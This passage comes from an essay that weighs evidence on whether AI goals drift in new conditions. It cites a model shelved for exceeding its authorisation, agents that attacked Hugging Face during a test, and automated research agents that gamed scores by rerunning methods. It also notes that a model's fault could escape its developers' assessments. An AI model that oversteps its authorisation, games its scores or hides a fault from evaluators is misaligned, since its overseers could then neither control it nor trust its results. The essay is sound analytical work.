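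Another example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October but shelved in September. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI did so because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

"Not reliably" could mean once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand, so we can't tell from the report how large the drift was. We also don't need evolution to explain it. If an agent is rewarded for finishing tasks, and going beyond its instructions sometimes helps it finish, training will reinforce going beyond them unless the score penalises this. Both cases support the weak version, in systems far more capable than a maze-solving mouse, but neither shows that the drift is catastrophic by default. OpenAI found the problem before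 the public could use Astra, whereas nobody could have held back human beings for further testing. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so testing isn't always safe either.

### Good behaviour in ordinary use

The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never appeared in training, and that developers keep giving these systems new tools and abilities. It argues that if goals usually failed to hold in new conditions, we should often catch the systems plotting against people, but we rarely if ever do. According to the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares set this direct evidence aside in favour of a theoretical link between evolution and gradient descent.

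Yudkowsky and Soares reply that language models are "noisy sources of evidence" about their own motives, because companies have trained them to imitate people and to be friendly products. This is fair, but it also applies to bad behaviour. If a chatbot's kindness may be only an imitation of kind people, a misaligned model's threats may be only an imitation of villains. It would be inconsistent to discount the kindness but treat the threats as evidence of motives.

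The record of ordinary use is evidence against a simple form of the strong version, in which almost any change of circumstances leads to disaster. It's weaker evidence about an AI powerful enough to ignore its users, because ordinary use never puts a model in that position. "Rarely if ever" also seems too confident given some of the 2026 incidents, though breaking into a company's computers is far less serious than trying to kill everyone.

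In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that ChatGPT wasn't misaligned just because people could deliberately make it misbehave. In 2023, it followed OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, but a clever user could quickly get around them. Pope points out that torture or starvation could make almost any person act badly, and he thinks the important question is whether someone seeks out or avoids such situations. When he asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, they seemed to prefer to avoid them. This is weak evidence, since training also shapes a model's statements about itself. Pope's distinction is still useful, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't responding to a user who was trying to corrupt them.

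### Repairing known failures

Stronger evidence comes from trying to fix bad behaviour and then checking whether the fix holds in new conditions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten common problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. They gave the work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours devising and testing ways to train a small language model, learning from each other's results. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour on a single chip.

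The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the available improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed and takes a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving the model on only the easy tests. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

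For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's behaviour on a further test that the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents trained against a single test, however, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so variety in training mattered here as it had in CoinRun.

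This is good evidence against the strong version, at least for problems that developers already know how to measure. Pope's rule predicted the result better than the analogy did, since training a model to behave well in several kinds of situation made it behave better in related ones. The process was also far faster than evolution. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, but it shows how quickly developers may be able to correct a fault once they have a good test for it.

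Most of the models in the study were small, with a few billion weights. In an early trial on a much larger one, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the unfinished model to an alignment score of 65%. The finished Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The unfinished version had already had some alignment training, so its score was not due to those examples alone.

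Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Anthropic's earlier model learned to cheat and then became misaligned more widely. This limit bears directly on the evolutionary argument, because later training might undo the improvements.

The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 are among the methods that the study reports. The authors warn that their agents made little effort to avoid being caught, and that a system that pursued its score more strongly might do more damage.

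In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research on tasks with no reliable test could go wrong even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. The work might contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor AIs notice, so developers could believe they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures they could measure, and they say their results may not apply to research that is harder to check.

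The same concern applies to system cards, the reports in which developers assess their own models, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A developer knows how it trained the model and can examine it in ways that outsiders can't. But it has a product to sell, and it can only look for the kinds of misbehaviour it has thought of. A model with a fault like the one in *Conditional misalignment* could do well in its assessment if none of the tests resembled the situations that trigger the fault.
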